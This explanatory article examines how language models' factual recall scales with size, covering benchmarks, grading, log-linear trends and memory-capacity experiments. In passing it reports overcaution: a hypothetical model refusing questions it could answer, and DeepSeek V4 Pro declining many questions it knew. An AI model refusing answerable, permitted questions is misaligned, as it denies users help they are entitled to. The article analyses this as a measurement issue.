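# How factual accuracy in language models changes with model size, and where it stops improving

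## What does it mean to test what a language model knows?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. Larger models answer correctly more often than smaller ones on average, but the size of the difference depends on which facts a tester chooses and what the tester counts as a correct answer.

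### How facts get into a model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values, so it contains no facts before training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program runs through an enormous collection of text. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

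Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence". Training on it makes the model a little more likely to predict "Florence" after "Dante was born in". One such sentence usually has little effect, but hundreds of them, in varied wording, tend to produce a model that completes the phrase correctly and can also answer a question about Dante's birthplace. Nothing in the procedure marks the sentence as true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as learning the distribution of language in a body of text, including its errors and half-truths. A second stage, post-training, then adjusts how the model behaves as an assistant, including how readily it declines to answer.

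Model size usually means the number of parameters. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to sit in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) draws on earlier work that treats these layers as a lookup memory. In this account, a pattern in the text so far, such as a reference to Dante's birthplace, acts as the key, and the layer raises the probability of a particular continuation, such as "Florence".

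A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that sends each token to only a few of them. Its size can therefore be given as total parameters or as active parameters, the number used for any one token. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, for example, has 109 billion total parameters but only 17 billion active ones. The active count largely determines how much computation an answer takes, but the total appears to matter more for factual accuracy, as one would expect if the facts are stored across the experts. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual accuracy, and active parameters for 41%.

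### From question to grade

A closed-book question is one the model must answer from memory, without documents or web search. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

The tester sends the question as the prompt, sometimes after a few solved examples that show the expected format, and the model writes a reply. A grader, often a second language model, compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", a reply that gives only his name is correct, with or without the minutes of his goals. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names both men. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice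 to look up the answer online. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

A simpler method is to match text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) counts a reply as correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer, a rule that would pass the reply naming both footballers. Numerical answers are also hard to grade. Asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, one model replied 8,333, while the reference answer was 8,282. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) added an acceptable range to such questions, which changed that reply's grade from incorrect to correct. This change in grading alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

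### What refusals do to a score

Refusals can distort scores far more than that. Suppose three models hold the same 40 facts out of 100 tested, and a guess on any of the other 60 questions has a one-in-ten chance of being right. The first model guesses whenever it is unsure, and the second refuses. The third is overcautious and also refuses 10 questions it could have answered correctly.

| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy | Score with 1 point off per wrong answer |
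| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesser | 46 | 54 | 0 | 46% | −8 |
| Careful | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 40 |
| Overcautious | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% | 30 |

The model that guesses ranks first on plain accuracy but last when the penalty is applied. On plain accuracy, models with equal knowledge score 16 points apart.

How large must a penalty be before guessing stops paying? Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with probability $c$ of being right can then expect

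$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, and zero from refusing. The expression is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 to a threshold of 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. In the table, where guesses succeed one time in ten, the guesser and the careful model would tie at a penalty of one ninth of a point.

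Penalizing wrong answers also changes the rankings of real models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 questions to 36 models and subtracted one point for each wrong answer. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but both ranked below Claude 4.1 Opus, which had 36% but made fewer wrong guesses. But under this penalty, a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

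The effect of model size on knowledge is harder to measure when refusal rates also change with size. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 5.1% for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, to 23.5% for Claude 3 Opus, the largest. But Haiku declined 75% of the questions and Opus only 40%. Among the questions each model attempted, accuracy less than doubled, from 20.6% to 38.8%, while accuracy across all questions more than quadrupled. Neither measure isolates knowledge, because the two models attempted different questions. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o are easier to compare because both attempted about 99% of the questions. Accuracy rose from 8.6% for GPT-4o mini to 38.2% for GPT-4o.

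### The main question sets

*TriviaQA* is the oldest of the question sets in common use. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and attached documents to each question to test reading comprehension. Later researchers used the questions closed-book, without the documents. The set leaves out facts that quiz writers find too dull or too obscure to ask about.

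*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced *PopQA*, a set of 14,000 questions that focuses on obscure facts. The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. A fixed template turns each triple into a question. The set covers only 16 kinds of relation, and for some of them a model can guess the answer without having learned the fact. For example, a person's name often suggests their nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a colour.

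*SimpleQA*, from Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 questions written by people. The writers could submit a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. The set therefore leaves out facts that all four replies got right, and a low score on it is weak evidence of how a model does on everyday questions. A second person answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers agreed. After checking 1,000 questions again, the team estimated that about 3% were faulty. Some were ambiguous, such as one asking for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed.

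*SimpleQA Verified* is a cleaned version of SimpleQA by Haas and colleagues. They kept one question per source document, which cut the set to 3,095, and removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions concerned the founding of Colombian municipalities). They then dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages, balanced the types of answer, and removed or corrected questions with conflicting sources, which left 1,073. Finally, they discarded questions that every leading model answered correctly, to reach 1,000. Average scores barely changed because this last step made the set harder, offsetting the earlier cleaning, which had made it easier.

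All four sets can only reveal knowledge that somebody thought to ask about, a limit that Giordano and Razniewski (2026) call availability bias in *Beyond Questions*. They instead ask a model for everything it can state about a subject and check the statements. This removes the fixed list of questions, but the result then also depends on how much the model outputs.

### The long tail and the stand-ins for exposure

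A few facts appear in the training text many thousands of times. Many others appear only a handful of times each, and researchers call these the long tail. A fact's exposure is how often it appears, and measuring it properly means searching the training text.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The count is rough, because a document can mention both without saying where Dante was born. When the team read 300 of the matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They also found that *TriviaQA* mostly covers facts with between 100 and 100,000 matching documents, so it has few questions about the rarest facts.

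Many developers do not release their training text, and even when they do, counting how often a subject appears in trillions of tokens takes a lot of computation. *When Not to Trust Language Models* therefore uses monthly Wikipedia page views of the question's subject as a stand-in for this count. Giordano and Razniewski use the number of Wikidata statements about the subject. Of their subjects, 62% had fewer than 20 statements and only 5% had 50 or more.

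Both stand-ins measure how popular a subject is, but a fact about a popular subject can still be rare. Many people read about a famous bridge, and its name appears often, but few of those mentions give the year it opened. Li found that models recognise names more often than founding years, and that the gap is wider for prominent subjects.

### Plotting accuracy against size

Li fitted accuracy against size using models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. On a linear axis, nearly all the small models would crowd together at the left edge. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase in size the same width.

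A logarithmic axis for model size also suits the way accuracy tends to grow. In a log-linear trend, $A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$, where $A$ is accuracy, $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha$ is the gain per tenfold increase in parameters and $\beta$ sets the starting level. For example, a hypothetical model family might score 30% at 1 billion parameters, 45% at 10 billion and 60% at 100 billion. These points form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, the curve seems to level off because the first 15-point gain took 9 billion extra parameters and the second took 90 billion. Returns are diminishing, but accuracy is still rising.

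The effect of size is easiest to isolate within a model family, a set of models that one developer builds in several sizes by much the same method. The models in the BLOOM family, which Kandpal and colleagues tested, range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters and were all trained on the same collection of text, so most of the difference between them comes from size. Models from different families also differ in training text, length of training and policy on refusals. Giordano and Razniewski found that Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored below the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (0.117 against 0.162 on a scale from 0 to 1). Two models with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, scored 0.220 and 0.192. These scores come from open-ended prompts, so some of the differences may be in how much each model stated. Comparisons across families are still useful because one family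 seldom has more than a few sizes, but a single pair of models from different developers provides almost no evidence about the effect of size.

### Three readings of a flat curve

When larger models do no better than smaller ones on a set of questions, the result can have at least three explanations, so it does not by itself show that size has stopped helping. Each explanation calls for a different response.

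Two of them come from the shape of the curve for questions of similar difficulty. Li describes it as an S-curve:

$$T(N) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(\log N - m)}}$$

Accuracy $T$ starts near zero, rises fastest around the size whose logarithm is $m$, and levels off at $L$. The constant $k$ sets how steep the rise is. The flat stretch at the bottom is the floor, where every model tested is too small to answer questions about these facts correctly. At the top is the ceiling, another flat stretch where larger models gain almost no accuracy.

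Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity. A tenfold increase in model size raised accuracy by about 7 points on the easiest tier, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the most obscure. The gains are small on the easiest tier because most models already pass it, and small on the most obscure because hardly any do. Li placed questions in tiers partly by checking which of six models of increasing size could answer them, so some of this pattern comes from the sorting method.

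When accuracy stays flat as models get larger, the height of the curve usually shows whether the test has a floor effect, with scores near zero, or a ceiling effect, with scores near the maximum. But a flat line near zero doesn't show whether even larger models would improve.

The remaining explanation is faulty questions, which can make accuracy level off at any score. If 20 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that has learned every fact will score about 80%, and the plateau will look like a limit on knowledge. Questions that don't make clear who or what they refer to have a similar effect. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that answered such questions were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of 471 replies stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context. A larger model still has no way to determine which of two namesakes the tester meant. Li's own automated check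 flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions, mostly because of shared names.

A model also can't answer a question from memory if its training text never contained the answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) guards against this by requiring Wikipedia to support every answer in its closed-book test, which makes it likely, though not certain, that the fact appeared in a model's training text. Another check is to let models search for the answers. Haas and colleagues report that models score nearly perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* when they can use search tools, which is good evidence that its questions have findable answers and that low closed-book scores reflect the limits of the models' memory.

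## How much does factual accuracy rise with model size on average?

In 2020, Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer tested T5, a family of Google models, on closed-book questions in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* The larger T5 models answered more questions correctly. The largest had 11 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Li has since extended the comparison to models about 145 times that size.

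The work grew out of Li asking each new model, for three years, what it knew about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. These answers illustrate models learning more, but they can't show how much of the gain came from size, because neither developer discloses its parameter counts. To measure the effect of size, Li needed many questions and many models of known size.

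### How the test works

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has seven tiers of 200 questions each. One question in the first tier is about the capital of Norway, and one in the last is about which country contains the mountain Tadekho Hill (Canada). GPT-5 wrote 401 questions, nearly all easy. About 82% of its candidates fell in the two lowest tiers regardless of the difficulty specified in the prompt, presumably because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. For the harder tiers, Li drew 557 questions from Wikidata and 345 from databases of computer science researchers. The other 97 were added manually.

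A question about a researcher asks for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The right subfield alone earns half a point, because a model could get it by guessing a popular field. Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule and questions about machine-learning researchers, whose work is overrepresented in training text.

Li sorted the questions using six models, called landmarks. The first is Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the fifth is Kimi K2.5 with a trillion, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. Each question goes into the tier of the weakest landmark that answers it correctly, and questions that none of the six answers correctly form the seventh tier. If a weaker landmark answered a question that a stronger one missed, Li took this as a sign that the question was ambiguous and dropped it, which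 removed about 15% of the candidates.

In the revised test, wrong answers and refusals both score zero. An earlier version deducted points for wrong answers, a difference that matters mainly for estimating the sizes of closed models. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores, so the tier with the obscure mountains counts as much as the tier with the capitals.

### About 16 points for each tenfold increase

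Li fitted a log-linear trend to 93 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They come from 19 developers. With $N$ in billions, the line is

$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + 0.242$$

For a model with 10 billion parameters, the logarithm is 1, so the predicted accuracy is 0.242 + 0.159, or 40.1%. The prediction rises to 56.0% at 100 billion parameters and 71.9% at a trillion. Each doubling in size adds about 4.8 points to the prediction.

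In this fit, size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2$ = 0.910), but individual models can still fall well off the line. The line predicts 56% or 57% for three dense models of similar size, whereas Command R+ (104 billion parameters) scored 46.6%, Command A (111 billion) scored 61.2% and Mistral Large (123 billion) scored 56.2%. The fit also looks tighter than it would on an unselected sample, because Li excluded models that refused excessively or seemed damaged by post-training. On a wider set of 100 open-weight models, $R^2$ is 0.815 and the slope is 14.9 points.

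I think the 15.9 points are not very reliable as a general figure because of the way the tiers work.

By design, the smallest landmark model answers the first tier and little else, so it scores about one seventh, while Kimi K2.5 answers the first five tiers and scores about five sevenths. The difference is 57 points over 3.3 tenfold steps in size, which sets a slope of roughly 17 points per step before any other model is tested. A question set with more capitals or more obscure mountains would have a different slope.

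The sorting can't explain why the other 88 models, most of them from other developers, fall near the same line. A log-linear trend also appears on *SimpleQA*, whose questions nobody sorted this way. Size accounts for 90% of the variation in scores across ten open-weight models with published results. Ten models is a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that the tiers alone produce the trend.

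*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) reran the earlier version of the analysis. It harshly criticized the code and found many ambiguous questions, but the trend held. The slope stayed at about 15 points when the analysis included only models above 10 billion parameters, only those below 30 billion, only dense models or only mixture-of-experts models.

### The trend inside model families

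Li's full results also show the slope within single families, which is the accuracy gain from the smallest to the largest model divided by the number of tenfold increases in size between them. Some of these models ran in thinking mode, writing out intermediate reasoning before answering.

| Family | Parameters | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 to 27 billion | 14.3% to 46.5% | 16.1 |
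| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 to 73 billion | 17.0% to 49.7% | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 71 billion | 39.2% to 52.2% | 13.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 (thinking) | 9 to 397 billion | 44.1% to 64.7% | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3, dense (thinking) | 8 to 32 billion | 42.2% to 46.6% | 7.3 |

Four of the five slopes are between 12 and 16 points per tenfold increase in size. The exception is Qwen 3, whose sizes span only a factor of four, so a difference of a couple of points in accuracy would change its slope a lot. Most of the families' slopes are a little below the pooled slope of 15.9, partly because mixture-of-experts models score 2 to 4 points higher than dense models of the same total size and cluster at the large end, which makes the pooled slope steeper. When the two types are fitted separately, dense models gain 15.1 points per tenfold increase and mixture-of-experts models gain 14.5. Even a comparison within a family doesn't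 isolate size completely, since developers sometimes train their larger models on more text.

Without thinking mode, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, went against the trend by scoring 60.1% to the 74.8% of V4 Flash, with 284 billion, because it declined to answer many questions. On the fifth tier, V4 Pro answered 34% of the questions correctly and only 2% wrongly, and declined the rest. Flash answered 78% correctly and 15% wrongly. In thinking mode, V4 Pro answered far more questions and led 77.3% to 73.0%, still a smaller lead than the 12 points the line predicts for that difference in size.

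### Total and active parameters

In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters are a better predictor than active parameters, but by less than the share of variation each explains (67% against 41%) suggests. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that most of the active counts fall between about 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range of sizes lowers $R^2$ even when the underlying relationship is just as strong. They prefer to test how well each line recovers the size of a model left out of the fit. In the earlier version of this test, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

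Comparisons between dense and mixture-of-experts models are more convincing. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion for each token. It scored 68.8%, which is close to the 67% that the line for dense models predicts at 671 billion parameters and well above the 48% it predicts at 37 billion.

Within model families, where differences in training matter less, scores also follow total parameters more closely than active ones. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones scored 54.8% in thinking mode. That was slightly above the dense 27-billion-parameter model (51.8%) and far above the dense 9-billion one (44.1%), even though it has the fewest active parameters of the three. In the Gemma 4 family, a model with 26 billion total and 4 billion active parameters scored 45.2%, close to the 47.0% of a dense model with 31 billion.

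This is probably because the routing component can send a question about Dante to one set of experts and a question about a bridge to another, so over many questions the model can use far more stored knowledge than it uses for any single token. However, the scores don't show which expert holds which fact, and models with more total parameters may also have had larger training budgets.

### Do newer models know more at the same size?

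Developers keep finding ways to get more out of small models. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\text{effective size}}{\text{actual size}}$$

where the effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. To estimate it, they trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions. Most models that small score no better than chance, so the team used larger open-weight models to work out how prediction quality translates into scores. Reading the resulting curve backwards turns a score into an effective size. A 2-billion-parameter model that matches a 6-billion reference model has a density of 3.

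Across 29 open-weight models, the highest density available grew exponentially at about 0.007 a day, doubling every $\ln 2 / 0.007 \approx 99$ days, or 3.3 months. For example, a MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters matched Mistral 7B, released four months earlier, with 35% of the parameters. Tsinghua University, where much of the team works, credits the rise to better architectures, training algorithms and data processing.

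If the law held for facts, a new small model should know as much as an older large one. Li tested this by adding release date to the regression:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the release date in months, and $\beta_2$ is the monthly gain for models of equal size. With the slope of 0.149 for the 100 models in this test, doubling the size corresponds to a gain of $0.149 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.045$, or 4.5 points. Li uses a density doubling time of 3.5 months, taken from the law's later journal version. At that rate, models of a fixed size should gain 4.5 points every 3.5 months, so the predicted $\beta_2$ is +0.0129, or more than 15 points a year.

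The coefficient was +0.0013, a tenth of the predicted value, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. Newer models score higher on average, almost entirely because they are larger.

The result is stronger evidence against rapid improvement than against slow improvement. The top of the interval is about 4 points a year, equivalent to doubling density every 14 months. When Li dropped the six models under a billion parameters, the estimate rose to +0.0020, or 2.4 points a year, just short of conventional statistical significance. The comparison with the densing law is also slightly uneven, because the law describes the best model at each date and the regression describes the average one.

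Refusals could also hide a gain if newer models decline more often. But Benjamin and Lawrence found a similar result with the earlier scoring, which penalized wrong answers and so favoured cautious models. They also tried controlling for developer and for model family, and removing the landmark models. The coefficient always stayed within 0.004 of zero.

Li says the result falsifies the densing law, but Benjamin and Lawrence disagree. They doubt the law for other reasons, including its reliance on tiny reference models, but they point out that it was never meant to cover the recall of facts. On their narrower reading, open-weight models of a given size got no better at recalling facts about rare subjects between 2023 and April 2026, though they improved a great deal at other tasks.

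Li's comparison with other benchmarks supports the narrower reading. The table gives the monthly gain for models of equal size. Developers published the scores for every test except *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

| Test | What it asks for | Models | Points gained per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 |
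| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Mostly obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| *SimpleQA* | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |

Xiao and colleagues included MMLU as their test of knowledge. Its exam questions do require facts, but a model can often find the right option by reasoning or by eliminating the wrong ones, which wouldn't work for a question like the founding year of an obscure museum. Some of the gains on well-known benchmarks may also come from developers training on similar questions, so the table probably overstates how much reasoning has improved.

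### A weaker effect among small models

Larger models were only modestly more accurate than smaller ones in a study by Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They tested 16 models on 3,000 short questions, and again on longer prompts that combined five questions at a time. The questions came from 600 Wikipedia pages, half of them among the most viewed and half among the least. Most models scored between 30% and 50%, and the team concluded that scale alone cannot dramatically improve factual recall.

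The largest of the 16 models had 12 billion parameters and the smallest had 1 billion, just over a tenfold range. Li's line predicts a gain of 17 points over that range, so a spread of 20 points among most of the models does not clearly contradict it. The models also came from five families and several generations, and training differences like those between Command R+ and Command A could easily obscure a 17-point trend. In Li's test, Gemma 3, one of the families in both studies, rose from 20.4% at 1 billion parameters to 40.0% at 12 billion.

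The questions also differ. Nearly two thirds of those used by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues ask about definitions, properties, equations or concepts, where a small model may be able to work out an answer from general knowledge. Li removed questions that a model could answer by rule. The 2025 study is good evidence that models of up to 12 billion parameters are unreliable on a mix of popular and obscure topics, but it has little bearing on models with 100 billion or a trillion.

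## Why does knowing more facts take more parameters?

A model can work out the answers to some questions. One procedure for multiplication covers every pair of numbers, so a model that has learned it doesn't need to store each product separately. But no general rule gives the founding year of an obscure museum. A model can reliably give that year only if its parameters store it, and they can store only a limited amount of information.

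### The least space a fact can take

Information theory measures that room in bits. Choosing among $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so two options take one bit and four take two. Li uses founding years as an example. If an institution could have opened in any of about 500 years, the exact year takes $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits. Clues reduce the number of bits needed. If a museum's name shows that it dates from the twentieth century, only 100 years remain, but the model still has to store 6.6 bits to identify the year.

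A counting argument shows why better design can't remove this cost. Suppose a model must learn the founding years of $F$ museums, and the years follow no pattern. There are $500^F$ possible lists of years, and a model that could learn any of them perfectly needs a different setting of its parameters for each one. If each parameter holds $b$ bits, $N$ parameters have $2^{bN}$ settings, so

$$2^{bN} \geq 500^F, \quad \text{or} \quad N \geq \frac{F \log_2 500}{b}.$$

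Storing the facts about a thousand museums takes about 9,000 bits. Developers usually train with 16-bit parameters, so about 560 parameters could in principle hold these facts. Trained models store far fewer than 16 bits of facts per parameter, and the value of $b$ they reach can only be found by experiment.

### Counting bits with invented people

Nobody knows how many bits of fact a web page contains, so Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on descriptions of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, then put these details into English sentences with varied wording. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits to specify. All the details together take 47.6 bits per person, plus a few more for the name.

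A model may have learned a detail only partly, so the count uses probabilities. There are 263 possible employers, so identifying one takes about 8 bits. If the model gives the right employer a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains and the model gets credit for about 7. If it gives the right employer a probability of 1 in 263, which is no better than chance, it gets no credit. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the credit for the tokens that state facts, ignored the connecting words, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

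Most of the models tested followed the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When models saw each fact 1,000 times in training, the best ones for each dataset reached 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Changing the number of layers, their width, or using a newer design made almost no difference. Even models without feed-forward layers came close, so the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, must be able to store facts too.

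The models could also use the facts they had stored to answer questions. After extra training on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half, and accuracy dropped noticeably only in models right at the capacity limit.

Capacity fell under worse conditions. The figures for the mixture-of-experts model and for mixed data are the clean-data results divided by the reductions that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

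| Condition | Bits per parameter, at best |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, 32 experts | about 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths junk text | about 0.05 |
| 300 exposures, seven eighths junk text | about 0.3 |
| 1,000 exposures, seven eighths junk text | about 0.8 |

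Quantization, which rounds the parameters of a trained model, makes the model cheaper to run. Rounding to 8 bits removed none of the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits removed about two thirds of it. That result comes from one rounding method, applied after training. A method that uses training to prepare the model for rounding might lose less.

The junk text was drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in it. It did harm mainly by slowing learning, since longer training recovered most of the loss. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a special marker in front of the useful biographies cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. On real web pages, a site's name could serve as such a marker.

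### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure using text that contains no facts. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048. A random token carries $\log_2 2{,}048 = 11$ bits, so a string carries 704. They measured memorization as the number of bits saved by using the trained model's predictions to encode the strings. As they added strings, the saving rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, and the average over many sizes was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter.

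The two experiments measure different things. In a random string, every token counts toward the total, and the model only has to reproduce the string in its original form. A biography also contains grammar and phrasing, which take up parameters but aren't counted, and the model has to connect a name to a detail across many wordings. The higher figure is closer to raw storage, and the lower one is closer to usable facts. Neither team ran the other's test, so it isn't clear how much of the gap each difference explains.

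Measured capacity varies with the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, which it reports as what its models achieved, not as an upper limit. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues published a retest, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They searched for the smallest one-layer model that could memorize a set of random triples perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact and tuning the training much more thoroughly than earlier teams. As the number of facts grew from 45 to 49,920, the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token, grew far more slowly.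 This seems at first to overturn the earlier results.

But each person or place in this experiment had its own token, so the embedding table grew along with the facts. In the largest test, the table held 99% of all parameters. Counting every parameter, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the result for the invented biographies. Because the two setups were very different, their agreement is good evidence that capacity is about 2 bits per parameter when a model has to link names to facts. Basareh and colleagues also showed that training affects how many parameters are needed. With the limited tuning common in earlier work, the parameters outside the table had to grow faster than the number of facts.

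### An early estimate for all of Wikidata

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used real facts, mostly from a table of 10 million companies, to measure capacity, the largest number of facts a model could learn with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew in proportion to model size, and a line fitted to their smallest models correctly predicted the capacity of their largest. They estimated from a similar line for Wikidata that storing all its roughly 15 billion triples would take a trillion parameters, not counting the embedding table, and 100 passes through the data.

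That works out at 67 parameters per triple, which seems high. At 1 bit per parameter, the capacity after 100 exposures, 67 parameters could store a whole invented biography. Some Wikidata values are long names or codes, which take more bits to store than a year. But Basareh and colleagues point out that the scaling tests used 50 to 200 passes, while capacity kept rising until about 1,000. The largest model also had only half a billion parameters, so the estimate extrapolates more than a thousandfold. It is better read as the rough size needed under light training than as the minimum size for a model that knows all of Wikidata.

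Lu and colleagues also found that learning both who runs a company and which company a person runs took models about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. In principle, the second fact follows from the first and should need little extra capacity. Basareh and colleagues found that models did use less capacity for facts that follow from other facts, but only after their more thorough tuning. The counting argument therefore gives the minimum capacity a set of facts needs, and an ordinary training run may well use more.

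### From capacity to a straight line

If capacity is proportional to size, a model ten times larger can hold ten times as many facts. Its score rises by only about 16 points, however, because the gain depends on which facts the model stores in the extra capacity and which facts the test covers.

If each fact takes $h$ bits, a model with $N$ parameters stores $K = bN/h$ facts. Suppose it learns the most frequent facts first, so it stores only the top $K$. Suppose also that a fact's frequency follows a power law in its rank $r$, proportional to $r^{-z}$. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law, with $z$ close to 1 (*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, 2025).

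The rarest fact the model knows is then $K^z$ times less frequent than the most common one, a distance of $z \log_{10} K$ orders of magnitude. If the test spreads its questions evenly over $D$ orders of magnitude of frequency, starting from the most common fact, the share the model can answer is

$$A = \frac{z \log_{10} K}{D} = \frac{z}{D} \log_{10} N + \frac{z}{D} \log_{10} \frac{b}{h}.$$

This is a log-linear trend that gains $z/D$ for each tenfold increase in size. With $z = 1$ and a test spanning six orders of magnitude, the gain is 17 points. That is close to Li's 15.9, but six was chosen for illustration, so the match is not evidence for the formula. In the formula, bits per parameter affect only the height of the line. Halving $b$ would lower every model's score in this example by 5 points without changing the slope, so the disagreement between 2 and 3.6 bits hardly matters for the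 trend.

The choice of questions matters much more. The next table gives the scores of the same four models on three tests, assuming a million facts with $z = 1$, 10 bits per fact and 2 bits per parameter.

| Parameters | Facts stored | Questions spread evenly over orders of magnitude | Every fact equally likely | Only facts ranked 10,001 to 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
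| 50,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 1% | 0% |
| 500,000 | 100,000 | 83% | 10% | 100% |
| 5 million | 1 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the first test produces a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On the second, accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply, because most of the facts are rare. On the third, it jumps from zero to 100%. Someone who tested only the two smaller models might conclude from the second or third test that size doesn't help.

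Li's own explanation skips this step and states that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically as the cutoff falls. But under a power law with $z = 1$, a cutoff ten times lower takes in ten times as many facts. The logarithm comes from the spread of the questions across Li's seven tiers. Each tier's S-curve rises at a different model size, so the average of the curves is close to a line.

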